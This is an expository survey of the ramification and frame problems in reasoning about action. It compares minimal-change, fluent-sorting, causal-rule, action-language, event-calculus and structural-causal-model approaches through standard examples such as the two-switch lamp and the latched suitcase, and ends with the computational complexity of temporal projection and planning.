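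A list of each action's effects doesn't tell an agent which actions other agents have performed. Lespérance and colleagues consider two approaches. The agent could assume that it sees every action, but this is too strong for many settings. Or it could allow for any number of unseen actions at every step, but it would then lose whatever it knew about fluents that others could have changed. Lespérance and colleagues expect that this would usually leave it with too little knowledge to be useful. The second approach works for their scheduler only because each person's schedule has a single program that may change it.

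The verdict applies to a model in which someone has already chosen the fluents, listed the actions and decided what can change what. Schubert saw this limit in his own method. He could write down every way for an object to change colour in a small robot world, but he had no uniform way of deciding which agents could affect which fluents in a situation drawn from a large store of world knowledge. He suspected that probabilistic methods would do better there.

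## Can indirect effects be deduced from constraints alone?

Reiter's successor state axioms require the modeller to know every way each fluent can change, including indirectly. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives an example of how long a chain of indirect effects can be. Someone flips a switch, which turns off a light bulb. In the dark, a person walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television, the television implodes, and the implosion sets off the fire alarm.

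Short chains also cause trouble if there are many of them. Thielscher also describes a main switch shared by n small circuits, each with one other switch and a bulb. In his notation, each law for an action lists all the action's effects in one case. Flipping the main switch then needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of switch positions, or 2,048 laws for ten circuits. But ten constraints contain the same information, each stating that a circuit's bulb is on exactly when both of its switches are closed.

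We could state only an action's direct effects, state separately the constraints that must always hold, and deduce the rest. Ginsberg and Smith's possible worlds approach and Winslett's possible models approach, both from 1988, work this way. Both look for the state nearest to the old one in which the direct effects and the constraints are all true. Ginsberg and Smith keep as many sentences of the old description as they consistently can, while Winslett compares complete states fluent by fluent.

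McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, restate Winslett's definition. Let S be the old state, E the direct effects and B the constraints. A state S′ is a possible result of the action if

1. E and B are true in S′, and
2. no other state in which E and B are true differs from S on fewer fluents.

"Fewer" refers to set inclusion, as it did for abnormalities in circumscription.

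The definition works well for a variant of the Yale shooting problem in which the victim is a turkey that may be walking. The constraint is that a walking turkey must be alive. The turkey is initially alive and walking, and the direct effect of shooting it is that it is no longer alive. A dead turkey that is still walking would break the constraint, so the only possible result is that it also stops walking.

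McCain and Turner prove that Winslett's definition is equivalent to one that doesn't mention distance. S′ is a possible result exactly when the facts in S′ are the ones that follow from E, B and the facts that S and S′ share, so every change has to follow from the direct effects, the constraints and whatever stayed the same. If the model also has a fluent for whether the barn door is open, the door can't swing shut when someone shoots the turkey, because nothing implies that it does.

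### The two-switch lamp

Lifschitz published a counterexample in 1990. Two switches control one lamp, as in many hallways, and the lamp is on exactly when both switches are in the same position. Suppose both switches are up, so the lamp is on, and someone flips switch 1 down. That leaves four ways to fill in the rest of the new state:

| Switch 2 | Lamp | Constraint | Fluents that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
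| up | on | broken | switch 1 |
| up | off | satisfied | switch 1, lamp |
| down | on | satisfied | switch 1, switch 2 |
| down | off | broken | switch 1, switch 2, lamp |

Two of these states satisfy the constraint. In one the lamp goes out, and in the other it stays on because switch 2 has flipped by itself. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both states are possible results under Winslett's definition. We can conclude only that either the lamp or switch 2 changed. Choosing the state with fewer changes doesn't help, because each has two.

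A more refined measure of distance wouldn't help either. The constraint is symmetric in its three fluents, because "the lamp is on exactly when the switches match" is logically equivalent to "switch 2 is up exactly when switch 1 is up and the lamp is on, or switch 1 is down and the lamp is off". All three fluents are true at the start, and the action directly affects only switch 1. If we swap the names of the lamp and switch 2, we get the same problem back. Any method that uses only the constraint, the old state and the direct effect must therefore treat the two outcomes alike, and it can prefer the one where the lamp goes out only if it is also given information about which fluent is the lamp.

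Thielscher explains the error by separating evidence from causes. If we walk into the hallway and see that switch 1 is down and the lamp is on, we can infer that switch 2 is down, because the constraint holds in every state. But this is an inference about where switch 2 already is, and minimal change treats it as a reason for the switch to move.

The same thing happens in Ginsberg and Smith's example, where a room has two ventilation ducts and is stuffy exactly when both are blocked. Suppose something is already blocking one duct and a robot pushes a bookcase in front of the other. The room becomes stuffy in one nearest state, while in another the first duct becomes clear.

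Minimal change also fails for the spoon in the cup, because leaving the spoon in the cupboard is as minimal a change as moving it with the cup.

### Constraints that forbid an action

In the lamp example, minimal change gives one result too many. In other cases it gives a single result even though the action is impossible. For this reason, Lin and Reiter (1994), in *State Constraints Revisited*, distinguished ramification constraints, which produce indirect effects, from qualification constraints, which add preconditions to actions. McCain and Turner note that Ginsberg and Smith had already drawn this distinction in 1988.

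"An object is in only one place" is a ramification constraint. If a cup is in the cupboard and a robot puts it in the kitchen, the constraint implies that the cup is no longer in the cupboard.

In Lin and Reiter's example of a qualification constraint, which McCain and Turner simplify, an emperor has ordered that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is already yellow. Minimal change implies that painting the first block yellow makes the second stop being yellow. The intended answer is that nobody can paint the first block yellow while the second one is yellow.

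(A painter could of course ignore the emperor, and then both blocks would be yellow. Treating the decree as a state constraint assumes that nobody disobeys it.)

The two examples have the same logical form. Let p stand for "the cup is in the kitchen" or "the first block is yellow", and q for "the cup is in the cupboard" or "the second block is yellow". In both examples, q is true at the start, the action makes p true, and the constraint is that p and q are not both true. But q should become false in the cup example, whereas the action should be impossible in the blocks example. A method that uses only the formulas therefore cannot get both right.

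Constraints of this form also arise in examples that don't involve locations. In an example from Thielscher, a spring connects two switches so that they can't both be closed. Here, closing one switch opens the other.

If the modeller labels each constraint as a source of either indirect effects or preconditions, some actions will come out wrong, because a single constraint can give rise to both. Take the constraint "if the turkey is walking, it is alive". When someone shoots a walking turkey, the constraint yields the indirect effect that the turkey stops walking. Now suppose the turkey is dead, and someone tries to entice it to walk. The direct effect of enticing is that the turkey walks, so the constraint and minimal change together imply that enticing a dead turkey brings it back to life. The sensible conclusion is that one can't entice a dead turkey, which makes the constraint a precondition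 of enticing.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Reasoning About Actions* proposes a language with different ways to write constraints that look the same in first-order logic but behave differently. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* argues that constraints referring only to the truth values of fluents are too weak to specify indirect effects, and that the situation calculus needs an explicit notion of causation.

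### Sorting the fluents

Lifschitz's own repair for the lamp was to sort the fluents. The two switch positions are "in the frame", meaning that they persist by themselves. The lamp is not in the frame, because whether it is on depends on the switches. Thielscher calls the two groups primary and secondary fluents, and defines the preference between states as follows. State T is closer to the old state than T′ if

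- T changes fewer primary fluents than T′, or
- T and T′ change the same primary fluents, and T changes fewer secondary ones.

"Fewer" again refers to set inclusion. When someone flips switch 1, it is the only primary fluent that changes if the lamp goes out, whereas both switches change if the lamp stays on. The state with the lamp out is now closer to the original, so the lamp goes out. Sorting fluents this way also works for the stuffy room, if the ducts are primary and stuffiness is secondary.

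Philosophers of language have reached a related idea by studying counterfactuals, sentences about what would be true if things were different. Ciardelli et al. used a hallway light with two switches in a survey about such sentences. They propose giving up minimal change and instead dividing the facts into a background, which stays fixed, and a foreground, which can vary freely.

Sorting the fluents adds the asymmetry that the lamp's formula lacked, but it can't help with the yellow blocks or the dead turkey. A preference can only choose among states that satisfy the constraints and the direct effects, and each of these examples has only one such state, so the turkey comes back to life however we sort the fluents.

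Sorting also assumes that each fluent belongs in one group. We can test this with three fluents: where the cup is, where the spoon is, and whether the spoon is in the cup. We apply two actions, each starting with the spoon in the cup and the cup in the cupboard.

- **Carrying the cup to the kitchen.** Either the spoon's location changes, or the spoon stops being in the cup. We want the spoon's location to change, so being in the cup must have priority over the spoon's location.
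- **Taking the spoon to the kitchen.** Either the spoon stops being in the cup, or the cup comes along. We want the spoon to leave the cup, so the cup's location must have priority over being in the cup.

These requirements put the three fluents in a strict order: the cup's location, then being in the cup, then the spoon's location. We therefore need a third group. By the same reasoning, a sugar lump on the spoon would require two more. With two stacking cups, either of which can hold the other, the order has to reverse depending on which one is inside.

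A modeller can avoid some of this by stating that taking a spoon removes it from whatever it was in. The spoon's removal from the cup is then a direct effect, so fewer effects have to be deduced from the constraints.

Thielscher found the same weakness in a circuit where a relay can pull open one of the lamp's switches, so that the switch belongs in both groups. A third group would fix that circuit too, but he objects that it would put similar switches in different groups. He also objects that the modeller would have to analyse the circuit's direct and indirect effects more deeply to sort the fluents correctly, although the sorting was supposed to help derive those effects. He lists several rival schemes from the literature, including one that sorts fluents into persistent, remanent and contingent ones.

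### Deriving effects from an ontology

Despite these problems, constraints are enough for an important class of indirect effects. Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, study databases of facts that come with an ontology, a set of general statements about what the terms mean and how they relate. A program called a reasoner works out what the facts and the ontology together entail. The model is open, so a fact that is neither entailed nor contradicted is unknown.

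In one of their examples, a person is cleared to enter a lab exactly when they are trained and have a pass. Suppose Amir is trained and the lab issues him a pass. The rule for issuing passes adds only the fact that he has one, and the reasoner then derives that he is cleared. If another action deletes the fact that he has a pass, it no longer follows that he is cleared. (It doesn't follow that he isn't cleared either, because the database no longer settles whether he has a pass.)

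Formally, let A be the set of stated facts, D the facts an action deletes and I the facts it inserts. The new set of stated facts is

**A′ = (A \ D) ∪ I.**

The ontology stays the same, and the reasoner derives everything else from A′ without searching for the nearest state. The law of inertia applies only to facts stated in the database. This distinction between stated and derived facts is another form of Lifschitz's sorting. If we store the positions of the two switches and let the reasoner derive whether the lamp is on, flipping a switch has only one outcome. But if we also store the fact that the lamp is on, flipping the switch leads to a contradiction.

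Sharafi and Shahbazi prove that this kind of update "solves the ramification problem", which they define by five properties. The ontology holds in every new state. Inserted facts are true, and stated facts persist unless the action deletes them. All other changes follow from these insertions and deletions. The modeller doesn't have to list indirect effects or write causal rules. If the effects of an action contradict the ontology, the reasoner reports the contradiction instead of silently repairing it.

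The theorem makes the third property more precise. Provided the new state is consistent:

- If something follows now that didn't follow before, the action added at least one new fact, and the old facts that remain are not enough to derive it.
- If something no longer follows, the action removed at least one fact from every minimal set of stated facts that used to support it.
- If the stated facts are the same as before, so is everything that follows from them.

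A second theorem covers defined terms such as "cleared". If no rule inserts or deletes the defined term, then in a consistent state the term applies to someone exactly when its definition does. A modeller can therefore add new definitions without changing the rules for actions, which is an advantage over frame axioms.

The proofs are only a few lines long because they rest mainly on the monotonicity of classical logic. They guarantee that every derived change traces back to a change in the stated facts. Whether the derived changes happen in the world depends on what the modeller chose to state.

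One of Sharafi and Shahbazi's own comparisons with Winslett shows how this can go wrong. Their version is abstract, but a concrete one works the same way. Suppose a database contains the statement "there is a cup or a glass on the table". Someone then clears away any cup, and the rule for this action inserts "there is no cup on the table". The first statement persists because the action didn't delete it, so the reasoner concludes that there is a glass. But if there was only a cup, the table is now empty.

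Winslett's method considers each possible earlier state separately, so it correctly leaves open whether there is a glass. The ontology update has all five properties here and still gives an unjustified answer. That answer would be right if we had *learned* that there was no cup, but here someone *removed* it.

The method also gives each action exactly one result, so it can't represent a coin flip.

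Sharafi and Shahbazi say that their result doesn't cover constraints like the emperor's decree. Suppose the ontology implies that nothing can belong to both of two classes, and an action puts a member of the first class into the second. The reasoner detects a contradiction. Removing the object from the first class would restore consistency, but so would refusing the action. Sharafi and Shahbazi call the choice between these repairs "a domain policy" that the ontology cannot supply.

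The modeller has to write this policy into the action rules. In one of their test cases, the rule for importing wheat explicitly deletes a fact about who is a taxpayer. Likewise, the rule for putting a cup in the kitchen would have to insert the cup's new location and delete the old one, as a STRIPS delete list does.

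## What do causal rules add?

The constraint for the hallway lamp has no direction, so it doesn't settle which fluent gives way when an action changes another. Causal rules supply the direction. Fangzhen Lin's example from 1995 is a suitcase with two latches, which springs open when both are up. The constraint is:

If latch 1 is up and latch 2 is up, then the suitcase is open.

Suppose latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. If someone lifts latch 1 and nothing else changes, the new state violates the constraint. Opening the suitcase would satisfy the constraint, but so would lowering latch 2, and minimal change allows either, as with the lamp.

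The unwanted repair comes from reading the constraint backwards, as "if latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, then latch 2 is down". Those two conditions are evidence that latch 2 is down, but they don't cause it to move.

In *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, Lin adds a predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, left unspecified, causes p to have the truth value v in situation s. The rule for the suitcase becomes:

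If both latches are up in s, then Caused(open, true, s).

If something causes a fluent to have a value, it has that value; otherwise it keeps its old one. Lin also minimises Caused, so nothing has a cause unless a rule provides one. Lifting latch 1 causes latch 1 to be up. No rule gives latch 2 a new position, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, so by the rule the suitcase opens.

Grünwald objected in an online discussion that it is unclear what must happen in the real world for a fluent to be "caused" to have a value. The objection is fair, because Lin's rule makes Caused(open, true, s) true whenever both latches are up, even if the suitcase has been open for an hour. This does no harm to predictions of what happens next, because the suitcase would have stayed open anyway.

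Gustafsson and Doherty (1996), in *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, get much the same result by making exceptions to inertia. In their logic, a fluent can change from one time point to the next only if it is "occluded", or exempt from inertia, at the later one. A causal rule occludes only the fluent in its conclusion. So when both latches are up, the suitcase may change from closed to open, but latch 2 may not move. Gustafsson and Doherty consider Lin's predicate and his way of minimising it "virtually analogous" to their own method.

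### Does every change have a cause?

McCain and Turner write a causal rule as φ ⇒ ψ and treat it as a rule of inference. Once a reasoner has derived φ, it may add ψ, but it may not go from "not ψ" to "not φ". Let S be the old state, E the direct effects and C the set of causal rules. Call a fluent or its negation a literal. Then S′ is a possible successor if and only if

**S′ = the set of literals derivable from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E using C.**

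Each fact in the new state must therefore be a direct effect, a fact that persisted, or something that follows from these by logic and the causal rules. S′ appears on both sides because the definition tests a guessed state. One guesses a state, finds the facts it shares with the old one, and checks whether the derivation yields exactly the guessed state.

For the suitcase, C contains the single rule "latch 1 up and latch 2 up ⇒ open", and E is "latch 1 up". Four states agree with E:

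| Rest of the candidate state | Facts shared with the old state | What follows after adding "latch 1 up" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| latch 2 up, open | latch 2 up | latch 1 up, latch 2 up, open | accepted |
| latch 2 down, closed | closed | latch 1 up, closed | rejected |
| latch 2 up, closed | latch 2 up, closed | a contradiction | rejected |
| latch 2 down, open | none | latch 1 up | rejected |

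The state with latch 2 down fails because nothing in the derivation gives "latch 2 down". If we used the constraint instead of the rule, "latch 1 up" and "closed" would imply "latch 2 down", and the state would pass. McCain and Turner prove that replacing constraints with the corresponding rules can remove possible successors but never add any.

Sometimes no state passes, so the action is impossible. Suppose someone tries to entice a dead turkey to walk, and the rule is "not alive ⇒ not walking". The turkey stays dead, so the rule implies that it isn't walking, which contradicts the action's direct effect, that it walks. The contradiction wouldn't arise if the turkey were alive afterward, but nothing causes it to come back to life. McCain and Turner's principle is that an action can't be performed if performing it implies a change that it doesn't cause.

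They can also separate the cup from the emperor's blocks, although the two constraints have the same logical form. Suppose p and q must not both be true:

- **For the cup**, the modeller writes "true ⇒ not both p and q". This rule always applies, so putting the cup in the kitchen removes it from the cupboard.
- **For the blocks**, the modeller writes "both p and q ⇒ false". This rule can only reject states, so nobody can paint the first block yellow while the second is yellow.

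The modeller still has to know which form to use. The form used for the cup has no causal direction either, so if we wrote the suitcase's constraint that way, the theory would again allow latch 2 to drop.

Another example shows why adding causal rules and then looking for a small change isn't enough. Someone puts water or wine on the table, but there is no wine in the house. A rule states that having no wine causes there to be no wine on the table. Under McCain and Turner's definition, the only possible result is water. They say an earlier method by Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg also allows a result in which the household acquires wine and serves it. McCain and Turner's definition excludes this result because serving a drink doesn't cause anyone to own wine.

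If we see a turkey walking, we should conclude that it is alive, but the plain inference rule "not alive ⇒ not walking" is too weak to let us infer this. McCain and Turner therefore also define a conditional, "φ determines ψ", which implies that ψ is true in every possible state where φ is true. With "not alive determines not walking", we can infer that a walking turkey is alive without concluding that walking causes it to be alive.

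### Passing effects on one at a time

Thielscher computes indirect effects in steps. His causal relationships have the form "e causes r if Φ", where e and r are literals and Φ is a condition. The procedure keeps track of the current state and of the effects so far:

1. Apply the direct effects of the action.
2. Choose a relationship "e causes r if Φ" for which e is among the effects so far, Φ is true and r is false. Make r true and add it to the effects.
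3. Repeat step 2 as needed. Any state reached this way, including the one after step 1, is a possible successor if it satisfies all the constraints.

In the suitcase example, the rule "latch 1 up causes open if latch 2 is up" applies after someone lifts latch 1. Applying the rule changes the suitcase's state to open, and the procedure can then stop.

The list of effects matters because the same intermediate state can come about in different ways. If someone closes either of the two spring-connected switches while the other is already closed, the direct effect gives a state in which both are closed. The other switch should then open, and only the list of effects records which one the person moved.

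Modellers don't have to write the relationships by hand. They supply the constraints and a list of pairs of fluents, where a pair (f, g) means that a change in f might directly affect g. Thielscher calls this list influence information. A program finds each way a constraint could fail and creates the repairs that the pairs allow. If each latch can influence whether the suitcase is open, the program creates two relationships:

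- Latch 1 up causes open if latch 2 is up.
- Latch 2 up causes open if latch 1 is up.

The rule "latch 1 up causes latch 2 down if the suitcase is closed" isn't created, because no pair allows one latch to affect the other.

Causal relationships also avoid the need for 2,048 action laws for the main switch with ten circuits. Each circuit needs only four relationships, so 40 are enough, and flipping the main switch requires applying at most ten of them. Adding a constraint can require new relationships but doesn't change the existing ones.

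### Did the lamp flash?

Thielscher's method can also give results that McCain and Turner's definition rejects. His example is a circuit with three switches, a lamp, a relay and a light detector:

- The lamp is on exactly when switches 1 and 2 are closed.
- The relay is active exactly when switches 1 and 3 are closed.
- If the relay is active, switch 2 is open, because the relay pulls it open.
- If the lamp is on, the detector is triggered, and it stays triggered afterwards.

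At first, switch 1 is open and switches 2 and 3 are closed. The lamp is off, the relay is inactive and the detector is untriggered. Then someone closes switch 1.

If we trace the relay's effects first, closing switch 1 activates the relay, which pulls switch 2 open. The lamp stays off and the detector is not triggered. This state satisfies every constraint, so it is a possible successor.

But we could also start with the lamp:

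| Relationship applied | Change |
|---|---|
| switch 1 closed causes lamp on if switch 2 is closed | the lamp comes on |
| lamp on causes detector triggered | the detector is triggered |
| switch 1 closed causes relay active if switch 3 is closed | the relay becomes active |
| relay active causes switch 2 open | switch 2 opens |
| switch 2 open causes lamp off | the lamp goes out |

Every constraint holds in this outcome too, but the detector is triggered. Thielscher accepts both outcomes, because the lamp may flash before the relay pulls switch 2 open.

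McCain and Turner's definition allows only the first outcome. The old state and the state with the triggered detector share just two facts, that switch 3 is closed and that the lamp is off. If we add that switch 1 is closed, we can derive that the relay is active and switch 2 is open. We can't derive that the detector is triggered, because that would require the lamp to be on.

Thielscher proves that his method finds every successor that McCain and Turner's definition allows, provided no rule has an "or" in its conclusion. His method can also find others, as the circuit shows. He argues that the aim is "not to minimize change but to avoid changes that are not caused". The method therefore allows the detector to be triggered, which is an extra change, because that change has a cause.

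One defence of the stricter definition is that it compares only settled states, in which all the constraints hold. The lamp is on only while some constraint is broken, so the flash is never part of a state that is possible in the model. On this view, a modeller who cares about flashes should represent the moments when they happen.

The order in which a program applies relationships also doesn't measure time. If the lamp is a tube that takes a second to light, and the relay opens switch 2 within a hundredth of a second, the lamp won't flash. The relationships still allow a flash because they don't specify how fast each change happens.

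When nobody knows the speeds, though, Thielscher's answer is better because it leaves open whether the detector is triggered. The stricter definition rules out triggering without any information to justify that. Prokopenko (2006) later developed a single semantics that covers both approaches.

Thielscher gives another argument for keeping track of effects. A turkey dies if it is standing on an open trapdoor. Opening the trapdoor under the turkey kills it, but the turkey is too alert to walk onto one that is already open. Thielscher includes a causal relationship from the trapdoor's opening to the turkey's death but none from the turkey's arrival to its death, so enticing the turkey onto an open trapdoor is impossible.

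The causal rule "on the trapdoor and trapdoor open ⇒ not alive" doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the only direct effect of enticing the turkey is that it is on the trapdoor, the rule implies that it dies. The example is less decisive than it looks, however, because a modeller can also list "the turkey is alive" among the effects of enticing. There is then no successor state under McCain and Turner's test, which is the answer Thielscher wanted.

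### From definitions to working systems

Action languages let a modeller write such rules in a short, fixed notation. In the language B, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz described in 1998, the example needs only two kinds of statement:

- lifting latch 1 **causes** latch 1 up
- open **if** latch 1 up, latch 2 up

B applies McCain and Turner's test to these statements, with inertia built in for every fluent.

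The language C and its extension C+ build on the theory in McCain and Turner's later paper, *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (1997), which also covers simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and things that change by themselves. In C+, the modeller declares which fluents are inertial. To get the sorting of fluents from the previous section, the modeller can declare the hallway switches inertial and let the causal rules determine the lamp's state. C+ also allows fluents with more than two values, such as a water level. A program called the Causal Calculator translates these descriptions into formulas for a satisfiability solver, which can predict outcomes or search for plans.

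B and C treat causal loops differently. Suppose two gears mesh, so that each one's turning causes the other to turn. Both are at rest, and someone rings a bell. B rejects a successor state in which both gears turn, because nothing in the old state or the action starts the derivation. C accepts it, because it requires only that each fact have a cause in the new state, and each gear's turning counts as the cause of the other's. A modeller can avoid this result by using one fluent for whether the whole gear train is turning.

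PDDL, the standard input language for many planning programs, has had a related feature called derived predicates since 2004. Modellers divide the predicates into basic ones, which actions can change, and derived ones, which the planner works out from definitions. For the spoon in the cup, they might define "inside" as follows:

x is inside z if x is directly in z, or if x is directly in some y that is inside z.

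When the robot moves the cup from the cupboard to the kitchen, the action changes only what the cup is directly in. The planner then recomputes "inside" from scratch and finds that the spoon is in the kitchen. An action can't set "inside" directly, so the definition never conflicts with a stored fact about where the spoon is.

However, a derived predicate depends only on the current state, which makes it wrong for the suitcase. If "open" is derived from the positions of the latches, pushing a latch down again closes the suitcase. Under the causal rule, the suitcase stays open, because "open" persists by inertia when the rule no longer applies. Derived predicates work well for facts such as what is inside what, but the modeller has to use a basic fact for an effect that outlasts its cause. In the suitcase example, each latch-lifting action then needs the additional effect that the suitcase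 opens if the other latch is up.

### A tap left running

The suitcase opens as soon as the second latch is up, but a bath overflows long after someone turns on the tap. As an informal guideline, Thielscher suggests that one step of the model should cover everything that happens until someone, such as the reasoner, has a chance to intervene. Nobody can intervene between the relay activating and switch 2 opening, so those changes belong in one step. The bath's overflow should be a separate event because someone can turn off the tap first.

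The event calculus can represent this because it has a timeline. In Shanahan's version, some events are triggered, meaning that they happen when certain conditions hold and need no agent. Suppose the water is 10 cm deep, the rim is at 40 cm, and the level rises by 2 cm a minute. The description needs the following rules:

- Turning on the tap starts the filling, and turning it off ends the filling.
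- While the bath is filling, the level after d minutes is the starting level plus 2d cm.
- If the bath is filling and the level is 40 cm, an overflow happens.
- An overflow ends the filling and starts water spilling onto the floor, which continues until someone turns off the tap.

If someone turns on the tap at noon and leaves, it follows that the bath overflows at 12:15. If they come back and turn it off at 12:12, the level stops at 34 cm and the bath does not overflow. The plan does not have to list the overflow as an action.

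The water level has to be exempt from inertia while the bath is filling. Otherwise the description would imply both that it stays at 10 cm and that it rises. The third rule also needs the filling to end, because otherwise the conditions for an overflow would still hold at the next moment, and the bath would keep starting to overflow.

Gustafsson and Doherty's logic also has explicit time, and they use occlusion for delayed effects as well as immediate ones. PDDL+ extends PDDL with processes and events for the same purpose.

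Representing time explicitly can give a third answer for the relay circuit. Suppose that each change takes one unit of time. After switch 1 closes, the lamp comes on at the same moment as the relay becomes active. One unit later, switch 2 is open and the detector is triggered. The lamp goes out only after that. The detector is therefore certain to be triggered, whereas Thielscher's method left this open and McCain and Turner's definition ruled it out. The answer depends on the assumption about delays, but that assumption is now explicit, so an engineer could check it. The circuit has since become a standard test, and IBM (2005) released a version of it among the example files for Erik Mueller's 2006 book on commonsense reasoning.

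### Setting one variable

Research on causation outside the theory of action produced a similar idea. In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes or background factors outside the model. Halpern and Pearl trace structural equations to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, and cite a 1995 paper by Pearl as the source of the framework they use.

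Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention on such a model. To compute do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and recalculates the variables that depend on X, directly or through other variables. All the other equations stay the same.

Suppose the equation for the suitcase is

open := latch 1 up and latch 2 up.

To lift latch 1, we compute do(latch 1 = up). Latch 2 isn't downstream of latch 1, so it stays where it is. "Open" is downstream, so we recalculate it, and the suitcase opens. If we instead observe that latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, we can infer that latch 2 is down. The model therefore distinguishes intervening from observing, just as a causal rule distinguishes causes from evidence.

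The two approaches differ in how they treat persistence. Like a derived predicate, this equation closes the suitcase when someone pushes a latch down. To keep it open, we need a separate variable for each moment:

open at t + 1 := both latches are up at t + 1, or the suitcase is open at t and nobody shuts it.

This has the same form as Reiter's successor state axiom. A structural model can therefore represent inertia, but the modeller has to write it into the equations.

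They also differ on impossible actions. Suppose a turkey walks only if it is alive, and we compute do(walking = true) for a dead one. The operator deletes the equation for walking, which was the only link between walking and being alive, so the result is a dead turkey that walks. Under McCain and Turner's test, the action is impossible because the rule is kept. Deleting the equation makes sense if we want to know what would follow if something forced a variable to a value, but it doesn't show whether any available action could do that.

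The do-operator represents an intervention as replacing one equation and leaving the rest alone. Real actions often do more. Someone who reaches for latch 1 may knock latch 2 down with their sleeve. To predict this, the model would have to include reaching for latch 1 as a variable that affects both latches, instead of setting latch 1 directly.

The usual models also exclude causal loops. The two switches connected by a spring form a loop, because each can open the other, and Thielscher notes that acyclic causal networks can't represent them. Such a network can't produce the flash either, since it calculates the detector's value only after determining that the lamp is off. But structural models combine easily with probabilities. If we know how often a latch jams, we can calculate how likely the suitcase is to open, which the rules in this section can't do by themselves.

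### Who supplies the direction?

All these methods require someone to say what depends on what. Thielscher's influence information is the least detailed, since a pair such as (latch 1, open) doesn't specify when or how the latch matters. But with 20 fluents there are 380 ordered pairs to consider, and the program treats every pair the modeller leaves out as having no direct influence.

The right direction of influence can also depend on which actions the model contains. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when at least one of two switches is closed. The switches affect the lamp, but a modeller might add an action called "turn on the light" whose only direct effect is that the lamp is on. Someone using this model would expect one of the switches to close as a result. To get that answer, Thielscher adds influences in the other direction, from the lamp to each switch, which gives two possible outcomes,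 one for each switch. He concedes that not everyone will share the intuition. Gustafsson and Doherty use the same example to argue that the precedence between fluents need not follow physical causation, and that choosing it is a domain-specific decision.

Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, use "domain omniscience" to mean the assumption that fluents change only in ways the reasoner knows about, and treat causal completeness as a stronger form of it. Causal rules make it easier to write down what a modeller knows about the suitcase, but they can't supply a dependence that the modeller has missed. Thielscher acknowledges in a footnote that one can't expect to derive an indirect effect if nothing in the description hints that it might exist.

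## How much computation does tracing consequences take?

Even when a model's rules are complete and correct, a program still has to apply them. How long this takes depends mainly on what information the program lacks, such as part of the initial state, the order of the actions, or their outcomes.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Tracing consequences is easy when the program has a complete description of the initial state, the actions come in a fixed sequence, and the rules are acyclic, meaning that no fluent depends on itself, even through other fluents. The program can then work through the plan one action at a time. Nebel and Backstrom point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (1994) that this takes polynomial time for STRIPS-like actions, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description.

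That could still be too slow for a robot that examines a million stored facts after each action. McDermott's sleeping dog strategy avoids examining them all by updating only those that have changed.

To include indirect effects, the program needs an index that lists, for each fluent, the rules whose conditions mention it. When a fluent changes, the program looks up those rules, recomputes the fluents they determine, and repeats the process for any that change. Suppose each action in a 100-step plan changes 20 fluents, directly or indirectly, and each fluent appears in ten rules. The program then checks 20,000 rules, whereas examining a million facts after each step would take 100 million checks.

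Acyclic rules help because the program can work out the value of each fluent before those that depend on it, and never has to revisit one. The two switches joined by a spring have no such order because each switch's position depends on the other's.

Without the index, the strategy misses some consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the robot updates the cup's location and the cupboard's contents but ignores any spoon in the cup, because its goal doesn't involve one.

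A program can also postpone the work by storing only which objects are inside which, and working out which room the spoon is in when someone asks. Recording that a ship has moved then takes no more computation with 10,000 containers aboard than with none. But the program misses effects that nobody asks about. A robot that blocks the second ventilation duct with a bookcase won't detect that the room is stuffy unless something prompts it to check the air.

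### Twenty unknown facts

If the program doesn't know the whole initial state, it has to consider every state that fits what it knows. In the simplest treatment Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe, the program applies the action to each possible state and collects the results. With 20 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible states, and each further unknown fact doubles the number.

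Shortcuts for tracing consequences often exist, but probably not always. For example, suppose an alarm has a test button and a long list of conditions, each of which specifies the positions of three switches. Pressing the button sounds the alarm if at least one condition holds. The problem is to work out whether the alarm will sound when nobody knows how the switches are set.

We can be sure only if every combination of positions satisfies at least one condition. A single combination that satisfies none would prove that we can't be sure, and it would be quick to check but might be slow to find. Deciding whether such a combination is absent is a standard co-NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, and co-NP is the class where a "no" answer does. The complete problems are the hardest in their class. A polynomial-time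 method for one would give such a method for all the others, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

So one action is enough to make prediction hard, even though its outcome is certain once we know the switches.

Finding a plan is harder still. The known results concern plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, in the action language A, a forerunner of B that has conditional effects but no separate rules for indirect ones. If the initial state is completely known, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed plan can be checked quickly by projecting it.

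If the initial state is only partly known, the plan has to work for every possible initial state, and checking that is as hard as the alarm problem. The planning problem then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at this level involve deciding whether something exists (here, a plan) that works in every case.

### Ten actions in any order

Ten actions with no fixed order can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 sequences. A plan often fixes part of the order, but many sequences can remain.

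In an example from Nebel and Backstrom, a robot called Robby starts in a hall with coins and a nearly empty battery. He has two lists of actions. In one, he goes to room A, makes a phone call and returns to the hall. In the other, he goes to room B, recharges and returns to the hall. Each list has a fixed order, but the two can interleave in 20 ways. Following Dean and Boddy, Nebel and Backstrom assume that an action attempted in the wrong place does nothing. Robby might therefore fail to make the call, for example if he is in room B when the call is due. Recharging a full battery would damage it, but this can't happen in any of the 20 orders.

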